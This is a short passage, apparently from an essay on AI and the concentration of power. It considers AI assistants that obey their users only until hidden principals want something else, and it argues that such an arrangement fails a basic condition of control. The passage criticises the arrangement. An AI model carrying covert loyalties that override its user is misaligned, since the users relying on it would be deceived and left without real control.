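This arrangement would hinder a usurper, because he could count only on the assistants loyal to him. Those loyal to his rivals might work for the citizens for as long as that suited their principals. But the citizens would be relying on a balance between people they had not chosen and did not know about. Each assistant would obey its user only until its principal wanted something else, so it would fail the first condition of control, that a system does what its holder asks when it matters.
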